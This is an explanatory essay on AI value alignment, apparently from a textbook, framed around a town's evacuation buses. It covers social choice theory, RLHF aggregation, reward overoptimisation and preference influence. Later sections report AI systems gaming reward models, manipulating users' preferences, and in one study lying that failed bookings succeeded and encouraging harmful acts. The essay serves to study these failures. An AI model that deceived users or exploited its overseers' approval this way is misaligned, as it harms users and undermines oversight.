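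Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in them has negotiated and agreed on. For the buses, the system is a dispatcher. Residents might agree that seats go by medical need, that pleas from relatives don't change the order, and that the dispatcher keeps any promise of a seat. The system would reject every plan that breaks a standard and use forecasts to choose among the rest. When Ana calls to say her father needs oxygen, the system should use that information, but it shouldn't move him forward just because she wants it more than other callers do.

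People can separate what they prefer from the standards they agree to. This is the best reply to a preferentist who says that agreeing to a standard is just another preference. Ana can want her father to board first and still judge that a dispatcher who gave him the seat for that reason would be doing the job badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods for training AI systems mix up these two kinds of judgement. A town could avoid this by asking residents "What should a dispatcher do?" instead of "What do you want?"

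Standards fail to guide decisions when they are vague or conflict. "By medical need" doesn't settle whether a patient on oxygen goes before a toddler, and keeping a promise to a healthy resident could cost a late-arriving patient a seat. Agreement also takes time, so the town has to reach it before the fire, and the clinic's patients are among the people most likely to miss the meeting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their paper a broad critical review and don't claim that any of its arguments is decisive. Their objections to relying on preferences alone are stronger than the evidence that people could agree on standards for every role an AI system might fill.

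### Values that people judge to be wiser

Residents who disagree about a standard might still agree that one way of thinking about the problem improves on another. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman use such judgements in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A language model interviews each participant about how an AI system should handle a difficult case, asks what they would pay attention to when making a good choice, and records the answer on a "values card". Participants then read about someone who moves from one value to another in a particular situation, and judge whether that person has become wiser.

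The result is a *moral graph*, in which the values are points and an arrow from one to another means that participants judged the second wiser in a given situation. One resident's card might be about noticing who has waited longest, and another's about noticing who has no other way out. If most participants judge the second wiser during a fire, the arrow points to it. On an ordinary shuttle bus, the arrow might point the other way. The planning system looks up the situation, follows the arrows to the values people consider wisest there, and ranks plans that serve those values higher.

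The study involved a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including how a chatbot should advise someone considering an abortion. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well. A similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ended up at the top of the graph, although nobody had designated these people as experts.

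This is encouraging evidence that people will accept the process, but it doesn't show that the values at the top are wiser. Participants might call a change "wiser" when it brings someone closer to their own view, and the model that conducts the interviews may influence how they describe their values. The arrows could also form a circle, with A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. Even a clear result such as "notice who has no other way out" can't be used to assign 20 seats until someone connects it to facts the system can check.

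The method's defenders can reply that asking people to judge the wisdom of values is more useful than holding a vote on boarding rules, because a vote only records which side is larger. People can judge a minority's value to be wiser if they recognise that it takes account of something they had missed. The prominence of values from women with direct experience is some evidence that this happens.

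### What people would want if they knew more

All these methods start from what people choose, say or judge now, and people may be misinformed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very advanced AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". This volition is *extrapolated* because the AI predicts what people would want under those conditions, and *coherent* because the AI acts only where different people's predicted wishes agree.

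In simple cases the idea is hard to dispute. Suppose Ana asks for a seat on the first bus for her father, who needs oxygen, not knowing that only the second bus carries it. If she knew, she would ask for the second, so the system should save him a seat there and tell her why. The system can predict her choice because she is missing only one fact. It is much harder to predict what she would think after years of reflecting on what people owe to strangers and to their parents.

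One objection is that the answer may depend on the path her reflection takes. If Ana first considers the special duties of children to their parents, finds them convincing, and judges later arguments in their light, she may conclude that a daughter is entitled to press for her father's seat. If she first imagines choosing a boarding rule without knowing which patient is her father, she may conclude the opposite, even though she knows all the same facts in both cases. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that there are many ways to idealise a person, and that nothing about the person may single out one of them as correct. If so, whoever designs the process of reflection partly decides its result.

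Another objection is that different people's reflections may never converge. Ana's neighbour could think as long and as carefully as she does and still believe that the decision should be based on the queue.

To handle disagreement, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI hold back when its predictions of what people would want vary widely, and that it require less agreement to block an action than to take one. A defender could deal with path dependence in the same way, by having the AI predict many paths of reflection and act only on what nearly all of them support. This is a reasonable safeguard for an AI that might otherwise impose one view on the whole world. It helps less with the buses, because if the system holds back, the seats go to whoever pushes to the front. The proposal also does not include an algorithm. For now, the town can explain the loading times, the oxygen and the bridge to residents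 before asking them to choose a rule.

### Comparing the seven

The town can combine these representations. It could agree on standards for a dispatcher in advance, write them as properties the system can check, and use residents' weights only to choose among the plans that meet them.

| Representation | What it stores | How it would fill the first seats | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward function | One number per outcome | Picks the rule with the highest expected reward | Loses people's reasons and ranks options they can't compare |
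| Value taxonomy | Abstract values, their importance and checkable properties | Scores each plan on the properties | A property may miss its value or count it twice |
| Scored norms | Preferences between states for each value | Picks the rule that most improves the state per step | Counts unlikely paths as much as likely ones unless someone adds probabilities |
| Personal weights | Shared scores for each value, and each person's weights | Ranks the rules separately for each person | Can't separate values that always occur together |
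| Role standards | Agreed rules for a role, such as dispatcher | Rejects plans that break a rule | Rules may be vague, conflict or leave out people who weren't consulted |
| Moral graph | Values, and judgements of which is wiser in a situation | Looks up the wisest values for a fire | "Wiser" may mean "closer to my view", and the values still need translating into seats |
| Extrapolated volition | A prediction of what people would want if better informed | Acts where the predictions agree | The result may depend on the path of reflection, or people may never agree |

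## Combining the values of many people

Residents disagree about the boarding order, but two buses at one door can follow only one, however the town represents its residents' values. To choose one, the town has to decide whom to ask, what to ask them, how to combine the answers and how to check the result. Each of these decisions can change which order the town chooses.

### Whom to ask, and what

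A survey can easily miss the clinic's patients, just as a town meeting can. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example of the harm a lopsided sample can do. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the grant. Surveying more of the same customers wouldn't fix this.

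The simplest question to ask a person is which of two rules she prefers, but her answer doesn't show how much she cares. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that with one such answer per person, a town where nobody minds either way looks the same as one split into two equal and passionate camps. Two answers from each person can reveal the mix of opinions if preferences have a fairly simple structure. The town could also ask residents to rate each rule from 0 to 10, but one resident's 7 may express as strong a preference as another's 9.

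### Two winners from the same rankings

Suppose 100 residents rank three rules: patients first (A), families first (B) and queue order (C).

| Residents | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B | C |
| 40 | B | C | A |

Majority rule compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other one head to head. The *Borda count* instead gives two points for each first place and one for each second place:

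A: 60 × 2 = 120

B: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140

C: 40 × 1 = 40

Supporters of A can say that a clear majority prefers it to B, and that B wins the Borda count only because C is on the list. Without C, A would win by 60 points to 40, and it seems odd for C to matter when all 100 residents rank it below B. Supporters of B can reply that nobody ranks B last, while 40 people rank A last. The Borda count treats the distance between two options in a person's ranking as a rough sign of how strongly she prefers one to the other.

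How good a sign it is depends on utilities that the rankings don't show. Both rows below fit the rankings above:

| Utilities of the 60 (A, B, C) | Utilities of the 40 (A, B, C) | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

A method that uses only the rankings has to give the same answer in both cases, so it can't always pick the rule with the higher average.

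The Borda count also rewards tactical voting. If 21 of the 60 falsely rank B last, B drops to 119 points and A wins. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more possible winners, any rule that picks one without using chance either lets some voter gain by lying in some situation or makes one voter a dictator. *Random dictatorship* draws one resident's name at random and adopts her first choice, so nobody gains by lying. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example in its study of methods that people can't manipulate.

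### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known limit on combining rankings in 1951. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, who may rank them in any order. A rule has to turn every possible set of rankings into one complete and consistent ranking. Arrow showed that no rule can do this and also meet these conditions:

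- If everyone ranks x above y, the result ranks x above y.
- The result's order for x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.
- No single voter's preferences always decide the result.

The Borda count breaks the second condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Suppose the 40 change their minds about C and now rank the rules B, A, C. Nobody has changed how they rank A against B, yet A now wins by 160 points to 140.

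Majority rule meets all three conditions but doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of residents rank three rules A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, a pattern called a *Condorcet cycle*.

Despite the theorem, majority rule gives a consistent ranking in some votes. In the 60–40 town, it gives the ranking A, B, C. It always works with only two options. It also works when the options lie along a line and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. If the town voted on how many seats to reserve for patients, and residents' preferences had this form, majorities wouldn't form a cycle.

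Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. If the town knew everyone's utilities on a common scale, it could add them up. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises John Harsanyi's 1955 argument for doing so. The argument assumes that individuals and society both follow the usual axioms of expected utility, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society has to rank options by the sum of utilities. Someone who cares about equality can still reject the sum. Halpern and colleagues compare an option that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both options have the same sum, but multiplying the utilities favours the equal outcome.

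### How a reward model counts votes

Developers of language models face the same choice, often without treating it as one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they fit a reward function, called a reward model, to raters' comparisons of answers, as the town could with Ana's comparisons of boarding plans. They then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. For two options, noisy-rational choice is called the Bradley–Terry model:

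P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This formula gives everyone the same rewards r. Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's judgement but isn't in the data, such as her income. They prove that, with hidden context, the fitted model ranks answers by their Borda count. Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof:

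1. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z, with each answer tied against itself.
2. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that minimise −Σ P(y ≻ z)·log σ(r(y) − r(z)).
3. At the minimum, a tiny change in r(y) makes no difference. This requires the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all z to equal the average of P(y ≻ z), which is the share of comparisons that y wins, or its Borda score.
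4. The average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

If the 100 residents compared the bus rules in pairs, a reward model fitted to their answers would look like this, with C's reward set to 0:

| Rule | Share of comparisons with other rules won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 |

The model predicts that 58% of residents prefer B to A, but only 40% do. Training can magnify the small gap in reward. Training with the standard objective multiplies an answer's original probability by exp(k·r), where k sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If a language model was equally likely to recommend A and B before training, with k = 10 it becomes about 20 times as likely to recommend B as A.

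Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's answer. The reward model then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A wins two and B wins one, so this seemingly routine data cleaning changes the winner to A.

The Borda count may still be a reasonable rule for a chatbot, because it favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them. Critics complain that this rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that it ranks answers by average utility if people's hidden differences are spread in the same way for every answer. This condition fails for the Pell Grant, where a minority cares far more than everyone else. But they warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. They also prove that no method can always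 recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons.

### Duplicates and ignored agreement

Suppose an official adds a fourth rule, A′, which also puts patients first but has boarding by the rear door. The 60 rank the rules A, A′, B, C and the 40 rank them B, C, A, A′. With three points for first place, A now has 220 points and B has 180, so adding a near-copy of A has made A the winner.

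This matters for language models because the answers that raters compare are often paraphrases of one another. According to Halpern and colleagues, Procaccia and others showed in 2025 that the standard method is sensitive to such near-copies, and that giving less weight to answers with many near-copies fixes the problem. This fix, like the similar one for noisy-rational choice, requires someone to decide which answers count as close.

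The Borda result also assumes that the model can give every answer its own reward. Real reward models calculate rewards from an answer's features, so changing one reward changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that add up weighted features, and proves that the usual ways of fitting them can violate two requirements. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model should rank that answer higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, and the model can express that ranking, the model should adopt it.

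*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a minimal example of a model contradicting a preference that everyone shares, which is easy to adapt to the buses. Suppose all residents give more weight to a child's seat than to a patient's. Plan 2 carries many more patients than plan 1 and the same number of children. Plan 3 carries slightly fewer patients than plan 1 and slightly more children, so everyone prefers plan 3 to plan 1. But the model has a limited total weight to divide between the two features. It puts nearly all the weight on patients, because this fits the comparisons with plan 2 most confidently, so it ranks plan 1 above plan 3. In practice, the limit comes from disagreement between raters, since a large gap in reward fits the data badly whenever some raters prefer the lower-scoring option.

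A more flexible model doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree and certain small neural networks can still violate unanimous preferences. Changing the data helps more. If the comparisons cover every direction of difference between answers evenly, and all the differences are equally large, a weighted-features model respects unanimity under some further assumptions, though it can still go against majorities.

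These theorems show that failures can happen, but not how often. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) offers some evidence from real raters. Its method penalises a model for each unanimous or majority preference the model gets wrong, and produced 16% fewer violations than the standard method on the Machine Deliberation dataset. The improvement is modest, which suggests that a model with few features can't satisfy everything people agree on. Nasipuri and colleagues also found an incorrect value in the proof by Ge and colleagues, but say the result still holds when the value is corrected.

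### How much welfare a method can lose

Even a method that breaks no axiom may choose an option that serves people badly on average. *Distortion* measures the worst case:

distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility of the method's choice

A distortion of 2 means that the best option could be twice as good as the chosen one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates distortion for utilities between 0 and 1, assuming that each person makes noisy-rational choices based on their own utilities.

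Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of residents get a utility of 1 from rule X and 0 from rule Y, while the other 80% get 0.1 from Y and 0 from X. At b = 5, the minority picks X 99% of the time and the majority picks Y 62% of the time. The pooled result is a tie, although X's average utility is 0.2 and Y's is 0.08. If there are many rules like Y and only one like X, every pooled comparison comes out about even and the town can't identify X. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if each person makes only one.

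Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (b/2)·(1 + exp(−b)) / (1 − exp(−b))

They also proved that the Borda count's distortion is at most D². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, have since lowered this to 2D, which is an improvement once b is above about 4. The table uses whichever limit is smaller:

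| b | Best possible guarantee (D) | Limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more consistently, because a consistent chooser gives the same answer whether she cares a little or a lot. Alipour and Goyal find that the Copeland rule's distortion also has a limit of 2D. Random dictatorship protects against lying, but its distortion is much worse and can grow in proportion to the number of options.

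*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible guarantee. It skips the reward model and searches for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. In a Condorcet cycle like the one above, it would choose each rule a third of the time. In the 60–40 town it would always choose A, even if the first row of utilities were true and B had the higher average utility. Its advantage is in the worst case, which may not be the town's situation.

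For RLHF, the guarantee can disappear because developers keep the trained model close to the original one. Suppose raters compared most answers with an answer z that the original model almost never gives. The reward model then fits these comparisons well but may misjudge the answers that the language model will actually choose between. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with b. If developers pair answers in a way that makes some pairs much more common than others, the distortion can have no limit.

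*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) bounds the loss in terms of the number of features instead of the number of options when utilities depend on a fixed set of features, so adding duplicate options doesn't weaken the guarantee.

### Collecting values in practice

Several projects have asked large numbers of people how language models should behave. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who rated answers in 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can see how results depend on who was sampled. The models' ranking varied by region. The sample was unusually broad, but participants came from an online research platform and nearly all the conversations were in English.

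A 2025 successor, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. A rater who dislikes both of the answers offered can't show what she would have wanted. The researchers therefore generated deliberately varied answers and collected almost 200,000 comparisons. The town would have the same problem if it asked residents to choose between two versions of "patients first".

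Other projects collect principles instead of comparisons. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers favoured statements with support in both main opinion groups. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. A model trained on the public principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and was about as capable. But choosing statements by consensus leaves out the questions that divide people most, which are the ones the town needs to settle.

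The *Habermas Machine*, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, is designed to help people find common ground through discussion. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several group statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, the members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The system still faces the problem of aggregation, because it relies on a voting rule, which selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. It also depends on predictions about individuals, and if these understate how much people differ, the statement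 may leave out a minority's objection.

None of these methods ensures that the people most affected take part. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Bergman and colleagues in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI. Their rules differed from the developers', partly because of their history of oppression. Li recommends involving such groups directly, but warns that this puts the burden on them to organise and explain their values, so communities with fewer resources may get worse results. In the town, someone would have to interview patients in the clinic's wards instead of inviting them to a meeting.

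### From agreed wording to particular cases

Like the standards for a dispatcher, principles that everyone has approved can still prove vague or conflict in a particular case. An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows what happens when a model learns from two principles without a rule for conflicts. They used a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They then tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and on ordinary questions:

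| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with the cautious method | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the combined model, helpfulness often outweighed harm, although nobody had decided that it should. The cautious method estimates a range of scores for each answer and uses the bottom of that range, which penalises answers that do well by one principle and badly by the other. It nearly halved the failures but made the answers slightly less helpful. The models are old, so the pattern matters more than the exact rates.

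OpenAI tried a more direct check in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult prompts, then compared their choices with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Most of the choices agreed with the document, and the company revised some passages where they didn't. The town could test its boarding rule in the same way, by describing particular queues to residents who hadn't taken part in the first vote, asking who should board next, and comparing their answers with what the rule implies. It should report the results separately for patients, families and people without cars, because overall agreement could hide a group that rejects the rule. It should also check whether majority rule and the Borda count pick the same winner. If they don't, residents should choose between the two methods before they know which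 rule each one selects.

### Serving different groups differently

Sometimes people don't need a common answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of pluralistic model. One presents the range of reasonable answers, another adopts whichever perspective the user asks for, and a third gives different answers in the same proportions as the population would. The town could do something like the third by dividing the bus seats. If 60 percent of residents prefer putting patients first and 40 percent prefer putting families first, it could fill 12 of the 20 seats under the patients-first rule and eight under the families-first rule.

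Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show how much average utility can rise when a model gives different groups different answers. Suppose half the users get a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from another, and the other half have the opposite preference. Any single policy for everyone gives an average of 0.5, but a policy with access to each user's group can give everyone 1.

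This becomes harder when groups overlap. Ana is a driver, a patient's relative and a parent, and each group may favour a different message. Learning a separate policy for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 policies, most of them with hardly any data. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm learns a single policy that takes all of a user's groups into account. With enough comparisons, it gives every group the guarantee D that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. If nearly all the members of a group share a favourite answer, and the model is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning almost no loss.

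They tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This is encouraging, but choosing a coffee affects only the person who drinks it. A second test used ratings that a language model made up, so it provides little evidence about real disagreement.

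The method also has drawbacks. Someone has to define the groups in advance, and the system needs data on who belongs to each, which may mean collecting sensitive information about health or income. A survey has to be about ten times as large to serve a group that makes up 1% of the population as accurately as one that makes up 10%. People who disagree with their group may still get the answer it favours. Although the town can send bus times to some residents and walking routes to others, they all have to share the clinic's 40 seats, so what one group wants can harm another. This would happen if patients' relatives preferred a message telling them to drive to the clinic.

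## What goes wrong when a system optimises its model of people

Whichever rule the residents agree on, the planning system still has to find a plan that carries it out well, and it judges plans using a model of people. That model may predict people's approval accurately for ordinary plans but badly for strange ones. These errors do little harm if the system compares a few ordinary plans. But if it searches thousands of plans for the one with the highest predicted approval, it tends to find one that scores well because the model is wrong about it.

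### How search finds the model's mistakes

Suppose the system drafts evacuation messages and uses a model of the residents to score each draft by how highly they would rate it. The score is the message's real quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system sends the highest-scoring draft.

| Drafts compared | Winner's score | Winner's real quality | Winner's error | Real quality if one draft in 200 is a popular falsehood |
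|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | −1.97 |

The winner's expected error grows with the number of drafts because a draft is more likely to win if the model overrates it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for this case, which with averages of 0 is:

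expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The two variances are equal here, so half of the top-scoring message's score reflects its actual quality. More search still produces better messages, but the gap between their scores and their actual quality grows.

The last column shows a worse case, in which one draft in 200 falsely says the bridge will stay open all night. Residents would like to hear this, so the model always ranks such a draft first, even though the draft's real quality is −2. The system seldom finds one among ten drafts but almost always does among 1,000.

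Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall. Asking people to judge so many answers would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the people. Smaller reward models learned from its comparisons, and the researchers then picked the answers that a small model scored highest. As they picked from more answers, the large model's score first rose and then fell:

R = d(α − β·d), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

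Here n is the number of answers compared, d measures how far the selection has moved from the system's usual answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it later fit a test with up to 60,000.

More data raises the maximum gain from optimisation, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that this maximum grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons people have made and K limits how far the system may move from its original behaviour. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the maximum by only about 41%. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks making results worse. The formula fitted their experiments closely, but these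 again used a reward model in place of people. A town with a few hundred comparisons should let its system optimise only a little.

The clearest warning sign is a predicted score that keeps rising while an independent measure of the outcome stalls. In a drill, for example, the town could test whether people who have read the message know when the bridge closes. Such measures are slow to collect and cover only what somebody thought to measure. The town should keep at least one of them out of the system's objective, because the system could learn to exploit any measure it optimises.

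Using several human models helps if their errors differ. If the system averages four models with independent errors, the real quality of the highest-scoring draft out of 100 rises from 1.77 to 2.24. The system can also lower a plan's score when the models disagree, but it will then reject some good plans that are merely unfamiliar. Neither method catches the message about the bridge if all four models learned from residents who believed it. It is simpler to keep the system close to its original behaviour. In the reinforcement-learning experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty for moving away from that behaviour had the same effect as stopping early, so it avoided some of the damage but did not improve the best result.

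As the biased-coin example showed, a forecasting system can also lower its error by making people easier to predict. An alarming forecast might frighten Ana into staying put, which would improve the system's score even if it left her worse off. The town can test for this effect by withholding forecasts from some residents during drills and checking whether they behave less predictably than residents who receive them, but those without forecasts lose whatever help the forecasts give.

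### The case for avoiding human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that researchers should put more effort into AI systems that don't model people at all. Their first reason is that human models make audits less independent. They imagine an advanced AI that designs a transit system for a city, whose officials inspect the design before building it. If the AI knows about transport but not about the officials, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it has also learned what they approve of, it may have fitted the design to their approval more than to the city's needs.

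Suppose half of all candidate designs are good, and officials approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. If the AI knows how to make bad designs persuasive, and officials approve 80% of those, the chance falls to 53%. The problem can still arise if the AI has no human models, because officials who reject designs and adjust the AI until they like the result are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker.

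A human model also makes manipulation easier, because the system can predict which mistakes people will make and what they will overlook. It makes some bugs more dangerous too. If a programmer reverses a sign in the objective, a system that only solves puzzles will solve them badly, but one with a detailed model of what people value could pursue the outcomes they most want to avoid.

Accurately encoded values also give other people something to threaten. Suppose the planning system can pay the caller who threatens the clinic, and it pays whenever the demand is less than the expected harm. If the harm is 100 and the system estimates a 50% chance that he will carry out the threat, he can demand 49 and get it. Five such callers would cost the town 245. If the town commits itself to never paying, and this deters all but one of them, its expected loss is 50. Demands just below what the system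 would pay suggest that callers know its rule. The town can keep the system's estimates secret and take away its power to pay, but then a person has to handle each threat, which takes time. When a commitment fails to deter someone, any resulting harm falls on the clinic's patients.

Kumar and Garrabrant's last main worry is that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself have experiences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such simulations "mind crime". A formula with three utilities for Ana raises no such concern, but a future system that predicts her panic by reproducing the workings of her mind thousands of times is a much less clear case. There is no agreed test for whether a simulation has experiences, so the main precaution is to use the simplest model that predicts well enough and accept some loss of accuracy.

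### Objections, and the effect of training on human text

One objection to avoiding human models is that many useful tasks involve people. An evacuation system with no model of residents can't predict whether they will read a message or turn back for a relative. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that avoiding human models is difficult, and that even a puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it. They don't consider their case against human models decisive.

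Rohin Shah, who led the study of learned biases described earlier, objects that avoiding human models would rule out a valuable kind of oversight, in which people judge how a system reasons as well as whether its answers are right. A system that learns from those judgements also learns about people. Shah thinks this oversight could greatly reduce the danger, and that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, since selling things requires a lot of modelling and physics very little. He also worries that a very capable system could start without a human model and quickly build one when it became useful, without having learned to act as its overseers intend.

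The disagreement depends on how well overseers can recognise manipulation. Garrabrant has come to think that the best argument for avoiding human models is that it gives overseers an easier test. They may be able to tell whether a system is modelling people at all, even if they can't tell honest reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning. Shah agrees that telling honest from manipulative reasoning is harder, but is more optimistic that overseers can do it.

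Developers of general-purpose systems have largely settled the practical question by training on human text. Kumar and Garrabrant expected a system trained on human text and video to be much more likely to model people than one trained in an artificial world. The language models behind digital twins had already learned a great deal about people before they were given any interview data. Deleting Ana's records from such a model's prompt removes facts about her, but leaves the model's general knowledge of how people react to fear or praise.

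The argument still applies to parts of a system. Separate programs can forecast how the fire spreads and how long the bridge will last without any information about residents, and the town can check both forecasts against physical measurements. Separating the programs makes the whole system harder to build, and the separation is never complete. A traffic program, for example, must include some assumption about how drivers respond to a red light.

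### Preferences that the system can change

So far, the human model has been wrong about what people approve of. A system can also raise its score by changing what they approve of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this by adding a variable θ to the reward function, for a person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions:

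reward = R_θ(s, a, s′)

The system's action may change θ as well as the state s. The same action can then have different values, depending on which θ someone uses to judge it.

Suppose the town keeps sending messages to residents after the fire. Ana values a quiet day at 1 and an alarming message at −2. The first alarming message makes her anxious, and from then on she values each further one at 3, because she wants constant updates. The system compares ten quiet days with ten days of alarming messages:

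| Preferences used to judge each plan | Ten quiet days | Ten alarming days |
|---|---|---|
| Those she had at the start | 10 | −20 |
| Those she has on each day | 10 | 25 |
| Those she has at the end | 10 | 30 |

Two of the three standards favour making her anxious. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement resemble the second standard, because they count each click as it happens. The usual way of training chatbots resembles the third, because people judge an answer after it may have influenced them.

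Using Ana's original preferences gives the sensible result here, but it can trap people. If she was already anxious when the system started, the system would keep her anxious, alarming her again if she calmed down. It can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to become a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original wish pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

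Planning over a shorter period prevents some of this influence. When messages are judged day by day, alarming ones score lower over two days (1 to 2) but higher over three (4 to 3). But a system that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait, which gets attention now and reduces trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious. The most cautious one allows a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to have. This protects Ana while she is calm. But once she is anxious, it also forbids a plan to calm her down, because her anxious preferences count against the plan. We can't tell manipulation from help by the numbers alone, since a good therapist also changes what people want.

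The town can at least detect influence by withholding the messages from some randomly chosen residents and comparing how the two groups' wishes change. If the messages are useful, the residents who don't get them miss out. The town also has to ask people, preferably before it sends the messages, which kinds of change they would welcome.

### Training on users' feedback

A system can learn to manipulate people without explicitly planning to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model trained over repeated rounds of conversation with simulated users, using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users who heard about the error gave worse ratings. In simulated therapy, it learned to encourage drug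 use and violence in users who wanted approval for them.

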